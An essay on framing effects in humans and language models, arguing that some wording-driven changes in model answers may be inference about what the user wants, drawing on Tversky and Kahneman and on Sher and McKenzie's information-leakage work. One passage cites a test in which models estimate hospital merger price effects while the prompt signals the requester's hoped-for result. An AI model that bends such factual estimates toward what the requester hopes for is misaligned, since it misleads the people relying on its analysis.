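# Framing Effects in Language Models as Inference About What the User Wants

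## What is a framing effect, and why would one count against a stable goal?

A framing effect is a change in judgement or choice that comes from describing the same thing in a different but equivalent way. Psychologists have studied such effects in people since at least 1981, and researchers now find them in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model's answer often changes when the same request is reworded or its options are reordered. A common conclusion is that the model has no stable goal, meaning an aim that stays the same across situations and, together with the agent's beliefs, explains what the agent does. One reply, drawn from the research on people, is that wording is evidence about what a speaker wants, so a model whose one fixed aim is to serve the person asking should sometimes answer differently when that person rewords the request.

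### Attributes, gambles and lists

The simplest framing effects involve one attribute of one thing. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, give the example of a new treatment for a rare disease. Some participants read that 85% of patients survive at least five years, and others read that 15% die within five years. The two statements are logically equivalent, but people rate the treatment higher when they read the survival figure. Psychologists call this attribute framing, and the more positive wording usually leads to higher ratings.

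Risky-choice framing is more complicated because it involves two options, a sure thing and a gamble, and the wording presents the outcomes of both as gains or as losses. The standard example is the disease problem from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to combat it. One group read about lives saved and another about lives lost.

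| Group | Sure programme | Gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved (152 people) | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose it | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody: 28% chose it |
| Lives lost (155 people) | "400 people will die": 22% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die: 78% chose it |

With 600 people at risk, saving 200 is the same outcome as losing 400, so both groups chose between the same sure programme and the same gamble. Yet support for the sure programme fell from 72% when it was described in lives saved to 22% when it was described in lives lost. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people measure outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 600 people then feels less than three times as good as saving 200, which makes the certain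 200 look better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Losing 600 feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, which makes a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths look better than 400 certain deaths.

In the third case the words stay the same and only the order of the options changes. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 opinion-survey questions to five models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The answer scale ran either from "Very important" down to "Not at all important" or in reverse. They also varied whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its text. All five models gave significantly different answers when only the format changed, and the shifts were often larger than the typical difference between the populations of different countries.

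### Description invariance

All these cases violate description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice. Decision theorists have been very reluctant to give this principle up. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman ranked the assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, by how hard they are to give up. Many theorists had already abandoned cancellation, the rule that a chooser should ignore any circumstance in which all the options turn out the same. Some had questioned transitivity, the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Invariance seemed essential, as did dominance, the rule that a chooser should take an option that is better in one circumstance and at least as good in every other. Theorists rarely state invariance as an assumption,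 because a theory that represents an option as a set of outcomes and their probabilities already leaves out how the option is described.

The 1981 paper argues for the principle by analogy. A traveller who sees two mountains switch in apparent relative height while moving along a road will conclude that at least one impression was wrong, even without knowing the true heights. Similarly, when someone's preference between two options reverses with the wording, this suggests that at least one of the preferences was mistaken.

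Tversky and Kahneman also showed that the inconsistency can cost money. They asked 150 people to make two choices at once:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

73% of people picked the sure gain with the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The risky gain with the sure loss, which 3% picked, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better either way. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the combined amounts and odds, all of them chose the better combination.

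Expertise did not seem to reduce the effect. The 1986 paper reports a study of lung cancer treatments in which 18% of respondents preferred radiation to surgery when they read how many patients survived, and 44% did when they read the same statistics as numbers of deaths. The effect was as large for experienced physicians as for patients.

Results like these led many researchers to regard framing effects as demonstrations of irrationality. The 1981 paper was more careful, allowing that acting on whichever description comes to hand can be a reasonable way to save effort. McKenzie and his co-authors go much further, arguing that invariance binds a rational chooser only if the chooser's preferences rank every pair of options and the two descriptions give the same information relevant to the choice.

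### From changed answers to absent goals

The case against stable goals in language models takes over the logic of description invariance. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. An agent with a stable goal ranks its options by how well they serve the goal, and chooses the highest.
2. Rewording a request, or reordering its options, leaves the options unchanged.
3. The model's answer changes when the request is reworded or its options change places.
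4. So no stable goal produced the answers.

Perrier and Bennett (2025) come close to this argument in *Position*, though nobody seems to state it in quite this form. They discuss language model agents, which are language models with added memory, tools and planning software that let them act for a user. They argue that to count as an agent in the normal sense, a system must keep its identity and properties through small disturbances, and its actions must fit its objectives. Language models are highly sensitive to wording, so subtle cues in the text can change an agent's goals and plans as well as its output. In their view, extra memory does not fix this, because the model receives the contents of the memory as more text.

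Their conclusion is weaker than step 4. They treat agency as a matter of degree, want developers to measure it, and do not object to people using these systems. They answer the obvious objection that humans and companies vary too by saying that a person persists no matter how anyone describes that person. They do not consider the objection that a change of wording might give the agent a reason to answer differently.

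Khan and colleagues conclude that a model's answers are largely products of how the researcher asks, and do not reveal "stable internal preferences". Casper told TechCrunch, in remarks that MIT News reproduced, that he had come to see models as "imitators deep down" that lack any "stable, coherent set of beliefs and preferences".

Step 3 is an empirical claim, and it holds often enough to take seriously. *FramingQA* (2026) tests nine open models on questions from law, medicine, finance and robotics, and finds that high accuracy on each phrasing does not guarantee robustness across phrasings. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) reports gaps between gain and loss wordings that usually shrank when a model could read more about each option, but rarely fell within the researchers' preset 10-point threshold. The size of the effect depends a good deal on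 the task, though. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), responses varied across five versions of each prompt by 9.3% on a questionnaire about values, but by only 2.5% on decisions in concrete scenarios.

Step 1 assumes that the goal ranks one option strictly above the others. An agent that is indifferent between two options, or whose goal leaves them unranked, can answer either way even if its goal is stable. In the disease problem, anyone who cares only about the expected number of deaths is indifferent, because that number is 400 for every programme. Khan and colleagues found something similar when they asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. The model produced a hierarchy of nations when it was forced to favour one side, but it chose a neutral option for every pair when one was available.

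Other evidence against coherent values doesn't depend on rewording. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, running from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent values should never choose an outcome less often as the outcome improves. GPT-5.4 met that standard in 41.3% of cases with reasoning switched off and 58.6% with it on. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere along the seven versions counts as a failure. But the failures are hard to explain as inferences from wording, because the versions describe different outcomes rather than the same outcome in different words.

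### What a goal does without beliefs

A man wants to be at work by nine and usually takes the train. One morning a neighbour mistakenly tells him that the line is closed, so he takes the bus. His goal and his options are the same as on any other day, but he chooses differently because he believes something different about the options. It would be odd to conclude that he has no stable goal of getting to work on time.

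Step 1 leaves out that a goal ranks options only in combination with beliefs. Besides step 2, the argument must therefore assume that rewording leaves the agent's relevant beliefs unchanged. If the goal is to serve the requester, those include beliefs about what the requester wants, and the request is often the main evidence for them. The reply is that the options are the same, but this assumption can be false because rewording can change that evidence. Using a request and its wording as evidence of what the requester wants is called intent inference.

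The lung cancer statistics illustrate how this could work. Of 100 surgery patients, 10 die during or soon after the operation, but 34 are alive after five years. Of 100 radiation patients, none die during treatment, and only 22 are alive after five years. Which treatment is better depends partly on how much a patient minds the risk of dying right away. Suppose a patient asks a model for a recommendation and gives all the figures as deaths. If patients who write that way tend to fear the operation more than others do, the wording is some evidence of what this patient wants. A model whose only aim is to serve the patient could then recommend radiation to this one and surgery to a patient who had listed survivors. Whether patients' wording does track their fears is an empirical question, and the argument fails for any rewording that has no such connection.

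It also doesn't apply where the right answer doesn't depend on what the requester wants. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) describes a test in which models estimate the effect of hospital mergers on prices. The data and the question stay fixed, and only the preferences expressed in the prompt about the result vary. A model may correctly infer which result the requester hopes for, but that isn't evidence of what the mergers did to prices.

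A changed answer has three possible sources. The first is random variation, the difference between answers when the same prompt is run more than once. Models normally generate text by sampling from a probability distribution, so the old wording might also have produced the new answer on another run. The second is surface bias, a systematic response to a feature of the prompt, such as favouring whichever option comes first, regardless of what that feature indicates about the requester. These two make up noise. The third is intent inference.

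Perrier and Bennett separate randomness from sensitivity to wording, but their second category does not distinguish surface bias from intent inference. Tests against chance can't distinguish them either. Khan and colleagues set the models' sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, ran each query three times, and checked the shifts against what chance alone would produce. This is good evidence that random variation did not cause the shifts, but it doesn't show whether surface bias or intent inference did. Surface bias seems much more likely for the reversed answer scale, since it is hard to see what a requester reveals by listing "Not at all important" first. The explanation is less clear for another of their experiments, in which models rated job applicants' cover letters in the role of a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. The ratings shifted significantly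 on three of the six cultural dimensions they measured. Khan and colleagues count this as instability because the role should make no difference to how good a letter is. But a change of role is hardly an equivalent rewording, and somebody who asks for a hiring manager's verdict may well want something different from somebody who asks for a coach's.

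## How can two equivalent descriptions carry different information?

A doctor can tell a patient that 85% of people survive a treatment or that 15% die. The patient learns the same thing about the treatment either way, but learns something different about the doctor depending on which wording the doctor chose. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie built their account of framing on this difference. The case for intent inference depends on their explanation of how wording can be evidence.

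### Two kinds of equivalence

Two descriptions are logically equivalent when each is true if and only if the other is, so every statement has infinitely many equivalents. In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie give the example of a cup that is a quarter full. The same cup is also three-quarters empty, and twice as full as a cup that is one-eighth full, but anyone who chose the last description would presumably have a reason.

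In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) introduced information equivalence, the stricter standard they think description invariance needs. Two descriptions meet it when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. Otherwise, they say, the speaker's wording leaks information. For example, if doctors tend to quote death rates for treatments that do worse than usual, a patient who hears a death rate has reason to be warier than one who hears a survival rate.

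Two logically equivalent descriptions can carry different information because the listener also learns which one the speaker used. Participants in a framing experiment know A only because somebody said it, and "the speaker said A" is not logically equivalent to "the speaker said B". Sher and McKenzie accept that if A and B are equivalent, anything that follows from A also follows from B, so knowing A can't support a conclusion that knowing B wouldn't. But they argue that this would apply to framing experiments only if experimenters could put the bare fact into people's heads without using words. They suspect that many researchers have thought of their experiments in roughly this way.

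A researcher can usually tell whether two descriptions are logically equivalent just by reading them. Information equivalence is harder to establish. *Framing Effects*, an encyclopedia entry by the same two authors, points out that it depends on how people talk, which has to be studied. Likewise, in tests of language models, anyone who rewrites a prompt can check that the new version asks for the same thing, but to know whether it is information equivalent they would need to know who tends to write which version, and when.

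### From a speaker's habits to a listener's inference

Let C be a background condition that matters to the listener's choice, for example that a treatment's death rate is unusually high. Suppose there are two wordings, "A" and "B", and that speakers use "A" more often when C holds than when it doesn't. Sher and McKenzie note that a simple application of Bayes' rule then makes C more probable after "A" than after "B". In terms of odds, the rule is:

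odds of C after hearing "A" = odds of C beforehand × P("A" given C) / P("A" given not-C)

The fraction on the right is greater than 1, so hearing "A" raises the odds of C. The matching fraction for "B" is less than 1, so hearing "B" lowers them. The speaker doesn't have to intend the hint, or even notice it, as long as their wording varies with C.

One of the 2006 experiments measured the two probabilities in the fraction. Participants rolled a die six times and described the outcome. Some had a die with five black sides and one white, and others had a die with one black side and five white. Sher and McKenzie had secretly weighted the dice, so black often came up far more or far less than the sides would suggest. When the result was three black and three white, 83% of the people whose die had one black side reported it as a number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five.

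We can use these figures to work out what a listener could learn. Suppose the listener thinks the two dice are equally likely and hears that the die came up black three times out of six. The chance that it has only one black side is then 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If the speaker had reported three whites instead, the chance would be 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%. Both reports describe the same rolls, but the speaker's choice between them is quite good evidence about which die the speaker was holding.

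### The reference point

Three blacks is a lot for a die with one black side and very few for a die with five. Speakers seem to mention whichever part of a whole is larger than they would have expected. McKenzie and Nelson proposed this reference-point hypothesis in *What a speaker's choice of frame reveals* (2003). A reference point is the level that a speaker treats as the starting point or the norm. Under the hypothesis, listeners also use this habit to infer the reference point from the wording.

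McKenzie and Nelson tested people on paper in the roles of speaker and listener. In the cup version, as McKenzie and colleagues describe it, a four-ounce measuring cup holds two ounces of water. Speakers were more likely to call the cup "half empty" if it had started full than if it had started empty. Listeners were more likely to infer that it had started full when they read "half empty" than when they read "half full". Similarly, speakers were more likely to quote a medical treatment's death rate when it was above the reference point, and listeners could infer the reference point from the quoted rate. So a patient who doesn't know how people with the disease usually fare has some reason to think worse of a treatment on hearing its death rate.

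The strength of the habit varies. Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, report that the effects in the original speaker study ranged from 0.41 to 1.37 on a standard measure, Cohen's *h*. The low end is about the difference between 60% and 40%, and the high end is about the difference between 82% and 18%. When they repeated the cup experiment with 200 people in Japan, the result was near the bottom of this range. "Half full" was chosen by 40% of people for a glass that had started empty and by 21% for one that had started full. Since most people in both groups preferred "half empty", a listener would learn little from that phrase. A listener who began with even odds would end up only 57% confident that the glass had started full.

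Honda and colleagues also asked people why they had chosen their words. Of those whose choice fitted the hypothesis, 47% mentioned the starting level. In a second experiment, 150 people first estimated how much water was in a picture of a nearly empty or nearly full glass. They then described a picture of a 500 ml glass holding 250 ml. Of those who had first seen the nearly empty glass, 52% chose "half full", compared with 33% of those who had seen the nearly full one. None of the people whose choice fitted the hypothesis gave the first picture as a reason.

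So speakers can leak information without knowing it. But the instructions in the second experiment never said that the two pictures were connected, so a listener who took "half empty" as a sign that the glass had once been full could have been wrong. The wording was evidence of what the speaker had in mind, but not necessarily of a fact about the glass.

The listener experiment closest to a request for help is Sher and McKenzie's 2006 pouring study. They gave each participant one glass full of water and one empty glass, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a square marked on the table. After the pouring, both glasses fit either description. Participants chose the glass that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. The result was the same when the experimenters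 compared requests for a quarter-full and a three-quarters-empty cup, and for a three-quarters-full and a quarter-empty one. Follow-up questionnaires showed that participants didn't realize the experiment was about how they understood the words.

This is a very small example of intent inference. The participants were trying throughout to do what the experimenter asked, but they responded differently to logically equivalent requests. The experimenter didn't actually care which glass ended up on the square.

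In a later study, *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) asked students to imagine recruiting for a college basketball team. The students read about a player with a "quite unusual" record who had either made 40% of his shots or missed 60% of them, and then estimated how a typical high-school player does. Among those who read about shots made, 55% estimated that the typical player makes less than 40%, which would make this player better than average. Among those who read about shots missed, 28% did. The average estimates were closer together, at 42% and 49% of shots made respectively. The phrase "quite unusual" probably enlarged the gap, as Leong and colleagues acknowledge, because it implied that the typical rate was some way from 40%, and readers had to infer from the wording whether it was higher or lower.

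### The speaker's attitude

Reference points can't explain all the information that speakers leak. In an earlier study by other researchers, people acting as supervisors gave a research team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie studied the speaker's side of this situation. Their participants read about a research and development team, then filled in blanks to describe it to a supervisor. One sentence required them to give either the team's success rate or its failure rate. Half of the participants read about a superb team whose members led their fields, took on very hard problems and had revolutionary successes. The other half read about a hopelessly incompetent team.

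The two teams had the same success rate, and there was no obvious reference point because the superb team had better researchers but also harder projects. Participants were still much more likely to give the success rate when describing the superb team. A supervisor who receives a success rate can therefore infer that the speaker probably thinks well of the team. Sher and McKenzie call this an implicit recommendation.

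A description can reveal the speaker's reference point or attitude, and the difference matters to a listener trying to serve the speaker. A reference point is a belief about what is normal or what came before, and it helps the listener judge the thing described. An attitude is closer to what the speaker wants. If a user asks a model to compare two job offers and describes one by its pay and the other by its commute, the wording may give the model some evidence about which job the user hopes to take.

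Sher and McKenzie have some evidence that people leak a preference between two options in this way. They gave participants a version of the disease problem which stated both that the sure programme would save 200 people and that 400 would die. Participants said which programme they preferred, then described the programmes to a committee that would decide, choosing for each outcome whether to write that people would "be saved" or "die". Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described that programme in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A committee member who began with even odds could infer from "saved" that there was about a 63% chance the participant favoured the sure programme, and from "die" about a 27% chance.

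Sher and McKenzie present the experiment as preliminary. Most participants, whichever programme they preferred, described one outcome of the gamble in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of lives lost, whereas the classic problem describes both programmes in terms of lives saved or both in terms of lives lost. The result therefore can't show what speakers reveal by choosing one of those matched pairs.

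Sher and McKenzie suggest that both kinds of leakage come from salience, meaning that speakers mention whatever stands out to them. Something can stand out because there is more of it than usual, or because it seems important or typical. They suspect, for instance, that people would describe a football team with thrilling wins and dull losses by how often it wins. They admit that the idea is vaguer than the reference-point hypothesis, since nobody has a general theory of what makes things salient. For the listener, the more reasons a speaker might have for choosing a phrase, the weaker the phrase is as evidence for any one of them.

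### Hypotheses, defaults and menus

Leakage doesn't depend on positive and negative words. In a 2000 study by McKenzie and Mikkelsen, participants imagined a world in which everyone has genotype A or B and personality X or Y. Some tested the hypothesis that people with genotype A have personality X. Others tested the logically equivalent hypothesis that people with personality Y have genotype B. All of them then learned about two people, one with A and X and one with B and Y. Most participants thought the person with the features named in their hypothesis supported it more strongly.

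To explain this apparent inconsistency, Sher and McKenzie cite findings that people usually phrase such hypotheses in terms of rare events, which make better evidence. Their example is the hypothesis that dwarfism leads to extra fingers. Someone of ordinary height with ten fingers fits the hypothesis but hardly supports it, because such people would be common even if it were false. Someone with dwarfism and eleven fingers supports it much more, because that combination would be very unlikely if the two conditions were unrelated. So a listener who doesn't know which features are rare can take a hint from the ones the speaker mentions. The effect of phrasing shrank when participants already knew which events were rare, and in one version it almost vanished.

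A default is an option that takes effect unless a person chooses otherwise. Changing the default doesn't change the options, yet countries that register people as organ donors by default have much higher donation rates than countries where people must sign up. In *Recommendations implicit in policy defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving and found that the choice of default can reveal a policymaker's attitude, and that people take the default as the recommended course. Participants were more likely to infer that policymakers thought people ought to be donors when donation was the default. They also saw automatic enrolment in a retirement plan, or the lack of it, as implicit financial advice.

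This is only part of why defaults work. The National Bureau of Economic Research paper *The Effect of Default Options on Retirement Savings* finds evidence for several causes. Workers who had to opt in, but could accept a preset contribution and set of investments, joined more often than under ordinary enrolment and less often than under automatic enrolment. So simplicity helps, but some people also seem to put off a step they would like to take. The clearest sign that workers read recommendations into these plans is that they put more of their own money into company stock when their employer made its contributions in that stock, even though the employer's choice did not set a default for theirs.

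The set of options can be informative too. Decision theorists often require that adding a third option not change which of the first two a person prefers, a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. McKenzie and colleagues think this principle has the same weakness as description invariance. Suppose a shopper wants ordinary ground beef but doesn't know how lean that is. At a counter that sells 70%, 75% and 80% lean, the shopper takes the 75%. At a counter that sells 75%, 80% and 85% lean, the same shopper takes the 80%. The choice between 75% and 80% has flipped, even though the shopper still wants ordinary ground beef.

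McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) note that laboratory experiments often use unfamiliar or invented options, which gives participants more reason to look for such cues. When users ask a language model to help them choose, they often supply the options themselves. Someone who asks which of three hostels to book has probably revealed something about their budget, even without mentioning money.

### When chance picks the words

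All of this assumes that speakers choose their words for reasons. In a framing experiment, experimenters usually assign the versions at random. The probability of "A" is then the same whether or not C holds, so the fraction in Bayes' rule equals 1 and the wording is not evidence about C. A participant who knew this would have no reason to respond to the wording. But experimenters rarely mention it, and the participant sees only the kind of description a doctor or a shop might give. Whether two descriptions are information equivalent therefore depends partly on what the listener knows about how the speaker chose between them.

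McKenzie and colleagues compare framing effects to a visual illusion. In a drawing by the psychologist Roger Shepard, two tabletops have the same dimensions on the page, but one looks longer and narrower because the drawing contains depth cues. If real tables cast those images on the eye, one table would almost certainly be longer than the other. McKenzie and colleagues also describe a man who lost his sight at age three and regained it 40 years later. He does not see the illusion, but he also has trouble seeing depth in the real world. Similarly, someone who never responded to wording would do well in a framing experiment but miss a good deal of what people convey in conversation.

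People in a psychology study know that nobody is really recommending a treatment to them, so the defence rests partly on habit. The pouring study gives some evidence that the habit is automatic, since its participants used the wording without knowing that it mattered. People also seem willing to defend the habit when they think about it. McKenzie and colleagues told participants that a doctor could describe the same treatment as curing 80% of patients or as leaving 20% sick, and showed them a pie chart to make the equivalence obvious. Just over half still thought it would be in a patient's interest to let the doctor's choice of words influence the decision.

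Researchers who test language models create the same situation when they write two versions of a prompt and run both. No user chose either version, so the difference between them isn't evidence of what anyone wants, but the prompt normally doesn't indicate this. If the model has learned from human writing that people who use different wordings tend to want different things, it could respond differently to the two versions even in a test.

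## Does that information explain why people respond to framing?

A listener can respond to a speaker's wording without using the information it carries. McKenzie and colleagues therefore accept information leakage as an explanation for a framing effect only if some background condition both leads speakers to choose one description over the other and justifies what listeners do when they hear that description.

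Suppose doctors who trained at a certain hospital quote death rates out of habit. Quoting a death rate then leaks information about where the doctor trained, but it gives the patient no reason to think worse of the treatment. If doctors instead quote death rates when a treatment kills more people than usual, the patient does have a reason to think worse of it. The experiments on reference points suggest that attribute framing often works the second way.

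Even so, a match between speakers' habits and listeners' responses doesn't prove that one causes the other. After reading that 15% of patients die, someone might rate a treatment lower simply because "die" is an unpleasant word. That would be the human counterpart of surface bias, and it would push the rating in the same direction as the inference.

### Associations and the order of thoughts

The psychologist Irwin Levin and his colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind, the associative account. People rate ground beef as tastier and less greasy when the label says "75% lean" than when it says "25% fat". On the associative account, "lean" brings pleasant things to mind and "fat" unpleasant ones, and these associations affect how people judge the beef. According to *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023), most researchers favour this explanation of attribute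 framing.

According to query theory, a second rival explanation, people judge something by searching their memory for evidence on each side, and the first search turns up more than the later ones. Someone who reads "75% lean" searches first for reasons to like the beef, and so finds more of them than someone who reads "25% fat".

Both theories fit the view that attribute framing is a bias, because neither a word's associations nor the order of a person's thoughts affects how good the beef is. They also give no obvious reason why it should matter who is speaking or what the listener already knows. If framing works through inference, both should matter, because a listener has less to learn from the label if they already know how lean beef usually is, and less reason to trust what it implies if they distrust the speaker.

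### Passing on the inference

In their basketball study, Leong and colleagues also tested whether the inference alone could produce a framing effect. Of the 414 student participants, one group estimated how a typical high-school player does, and another used a slider from 0 to 10 to rate how valuable the player described would be to the team. The average rating was 4.93 among those who read that he had made 40% of his shots and 3.42 among those who read that he had missed 60%. This difference of 0.81 standard deviations is a large but otherwise ordinary attribute framing effect.

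A third group read both that the player had made 40% of his shots and that he had missed 60%. They also read, as fact, how often typical players make and miss their shots, but these figures came from the estimate of an earlier participant at the same computer. If that participant had guessed that typical players make 25% of their shots, the next person read that they make 25% and miss 75%. Psychologists call this a yoked design, and researchers could run it on language models by passing one model's estimate to another.

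People in the third group rated the player at 5.50 on average when their figure came from someone who had read about shots made, and at 4.46 when that person had read about shots missed (*d* = 0.40). The gap is about two-thirds of the ordinary effect in rating points, but only half in standard deviations because the ratings in this group were more spread out, as expected when people receive very different figures. Leong and colleagues found no significant difference between the two effects, but with about 130 people in each comparison they could easily have missed one.

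So the inference is enough to produce a framing effect, but this doesn't show that it usually does. The third group saw a figure for the typical player, whereas someone who reads only that a player missed 60% of his shots may never think about typical players.

Associations could also have shaped the estimates themselves. If "made" creates a good impression of the player, people may assume that other players are worse. Leong and colleagues accept that this could have contributed, but doubt it is essential, because people draw similar inferences about dice and cups of water, which they have little reason to like or dislike.

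### What basketball fans already know

If people use wording to fill a gap in their knowledge, people who already have that knowledge should respond less to framing. Leong and colleagues tested this online with 364 people, more than half of them recruited as fans of the NBA, the North American professional basketball league. Participants imagined scouting for an NBA team and read about a player described as either making 60% of his free throws or missing 40%. Only six of the 122 players in that season's NBA statistics had made less than 60%, so a knowledgeable fan would recognize a poor record under either description.

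Everyone also took a six-question quiz about the league and its rules, with ten seconds for each question. Leong and colleagues estimated a framing effect of 2.27 rating points for people who got every answer wrong and 0.56 for people who got every answer right. The same participants rated a medical treatment described either as one that 85% of patients survived or as one that 15% did not survive. Basketball knowledge made almost no difference to the framing effect for the treatment, estimated at 2.46 and 2.38 respectively, so people who knew basketball were evidently not just harder to influence in general.

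This is hard to explain on the associative account, since "made" should sound as pleasant to a fan as to anyone else. A defender could reply that associations matter less when people have firm knowledge to go on. Leong and colleagues checked a related possibility, that the fans' ratings varied less and so left less room for any effect, and found no sign of it.

The result is not very secure, though. The interaction between wording and quiz score was only modestly significant (*p* = 0.036), and the earlier experiment had found no difference by self-reported knowledge. In an analysis by gender that a reviewer suggested, the predicted pattern appeared among women but not men, who showed no framing effect whatever their score. Leong and colleagues point out that knowledge can only reduce an effect in a group that has one. But this doesn't explain why men who knew little about basketball were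 unaffected by the wording.

This explanation must also account for the lung cancer study, in which the effect was as large for experienced physicians as for patients. Leong and colleagues reply that such hypothetical cases give physicians too little context to apply what they know. They expect expertise to reduce the effect only when it supplies the fact that a listener would otherwise infer. Even then, some effect could remain, because a fan who knows the usual free-throw percentage might still take "missed" as a sign that whoever wrote the file dislikes the player.

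### When the wording shouldn't count

Experimenters assign wordings at random, but they rarely tell participants so. *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture* (Leong, 2020) reports an exception, an experiment with 439 students. Some read that a fellow recruiter had chosen how to phrase a basketball player's record, and others read that a computer had chosen the phrasing at random. The framing effect did not differ significantly between the two groups.

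Two further experiments, with 817 students in all, described a friend reading from a torn label on a package of ground beef. If the tear removed the fat content, the friend had little choice but to say "85% lean", so the wording should influence the students less. If the tear removed the lean content and the friend said "85% lean" anyway, the wording should influence them more. Neither kind of tear made a detectable difference.

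These results seem to count against the leakage account, because a computer that picks words at random has no reference point or attitude to reveal. Sher and McKenzie anticipated this problem in 2006 with a comparison. Bob may know that the slight upward curl of Sue's mouth comes from a nervous disorder and still get the impression that she is happy. Similarly, people may infer things from wording so quickly and automatically that being told the wording is random doesn't stop them.

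That is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test. If listeners still respond to wording that they know means nothing, their response looks much like an association. It is also no longer ideally rational, even if the habit behind it works well in ordinary conversation.

Leong then tried a game instead of an explanation. In each of 32 rounds, one student in a pair, the speaker, saw two partly filled cups and told the other, the listener, either how full or how empty the first cup was. The listener guessed whether the first cup was fuller or emptier than the second, which only the speaker could see. In the first 16 rounds, both players scored if the guess was right. Listeners guessed "fuller" after 76% of the "full" messages and 33% of the "empty" ones. In the last 16 rounds, the speaker scored only if the guess was wrong. Speakers stopped choosing their words by comparing the cups,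 and listeners guessed "fuller" about half the time after either message.

So listeners can stop relying on wording when the speaker has a reason to mislead them. Leong cites a similar game about defaults, in which people accepted the default 90% of the time when their interests matched those of the person who set it, and 58% of the time when they didn't.

However, listeners in the cup game got feedback after every round, so they may have learned by trial and error that the messages had become useless. In a follow-up with 49 pairs, all playing cooperatively, Leong reversed the question and asked listeners whether the second cup was fuller or emptier than the first. Speakers and listeners were then equally likely (40% each) to coordinate on the code that information leakage predicts and on the opposite code. Some of the original result may therefore have come from matching the word "full"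 with the answer "fuller".

Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested both ideas on a larger scale in six preregistered experiments with 1,211 people. A speaker might describe the same gamble as having a 90% chance of winning or a 10% chance of losing, and a listener might take the first description as a recommendation to accept the risk. The researchers varied how much freedom the speaker seemed to have in choosing the description, and whether speaker and listener were cooperating or competing.

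Competition consistently reduced the framing effect, whether the same people or different people saw the two descriptions. Limiting the speaker's freedom reduced it only occasionally, mostly when the same people saw both. Associations alone can't easily explain the effect of competition, because "winning" is as pleasant a word from a rival as from a friend. The weaker effect of limiting freedom fits the leakage account less well, since even a friendly speaker's words reveal nothing if the speaker couldn't choose them. People seem to consider a speaker's motives more readily than whether the speaker had a choice.

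### Taking the hint and rejecting it

In *Even simple framing effects are rational*, Flusberg, Thibodeau and Holmes (2022) argue that many framing effects come from people's ordinary reasoning about what a speaker means. If so, people who are better at that reasoning should be more affected by framing. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, with two preregistered experiments on 1,593 people.

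The study used sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which sounds egalitarian but treats boys as the standard. In the first experiment, 597 American adults read a report that the two sexes had performed equally well, with either boys or girls as the standard, and then had to choose which sex was naturally more skilled. Later they answered eight questions about invented groups. For one, they chose which of two sentences a journalist would write if he privately believed that Arigans run better than Balurians. For others, they read the journalist's sentence and judged what he believed.

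People who chose the group the report had used as the standard got 80% of these questions right on average, compared with 70% for everyone else. The difference remained after Holmes and colleagues controlled for reflective thinking, skill at reading other people's mental states and the wish to make a good impression. In the second experiment, which compared children from two Canadian provinces or two American states, the figures were 83% and 75%. These correlations are modest, but they count against the view that framing effects are lapses in understanding.

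People who understood the hint did not always accept it. Holmes and colleagues asked people which part of the report had influenced them most. Among those who didn't cite one of the key sentences, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard, and 35% chose boys when girls were the standard. Among those who did cite one, 51% and 29% chose boys, although they had scored no worse on the eight questions. Holmes and colleagues suggest that many of those who cited a key sentence noticed the stereotype and resisted it. When the report compared children from Montana and Wyoming, with no stereotype to resist, citing a sentence made no significant difference. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is indirect because it relies on people's explanations after the fact.

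This case fits the two-part requirement less well than the medical one. The sentence is some evidence that its writer thinks boys are better at maths. But the participants had to say which sex *is* better, and the report described test scores from about seven million students that showed no difference. A reader could be right about the writer's belief and still have little reason to share it. The forced choice may have exaggerated the hint's effect, since participants who thought the sexes equal still had to pick one.

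### Two options in the same frame

McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established the leakage account for risky choice. A speaker can recommend a single team by giving its success rate. But in the disease problem the speaker describes both programmes in terms of lives saved, so it is much less clear why the speaker would be recommending the certain one.

To meet the two-part requirement, researchers would have to find a condition that leads speakers to describe both programmes as saving lives and makes the sure programme the better choice. Sher and McKenzie's committee experiment is suggestive, but most participants mixed the two kinds of description.

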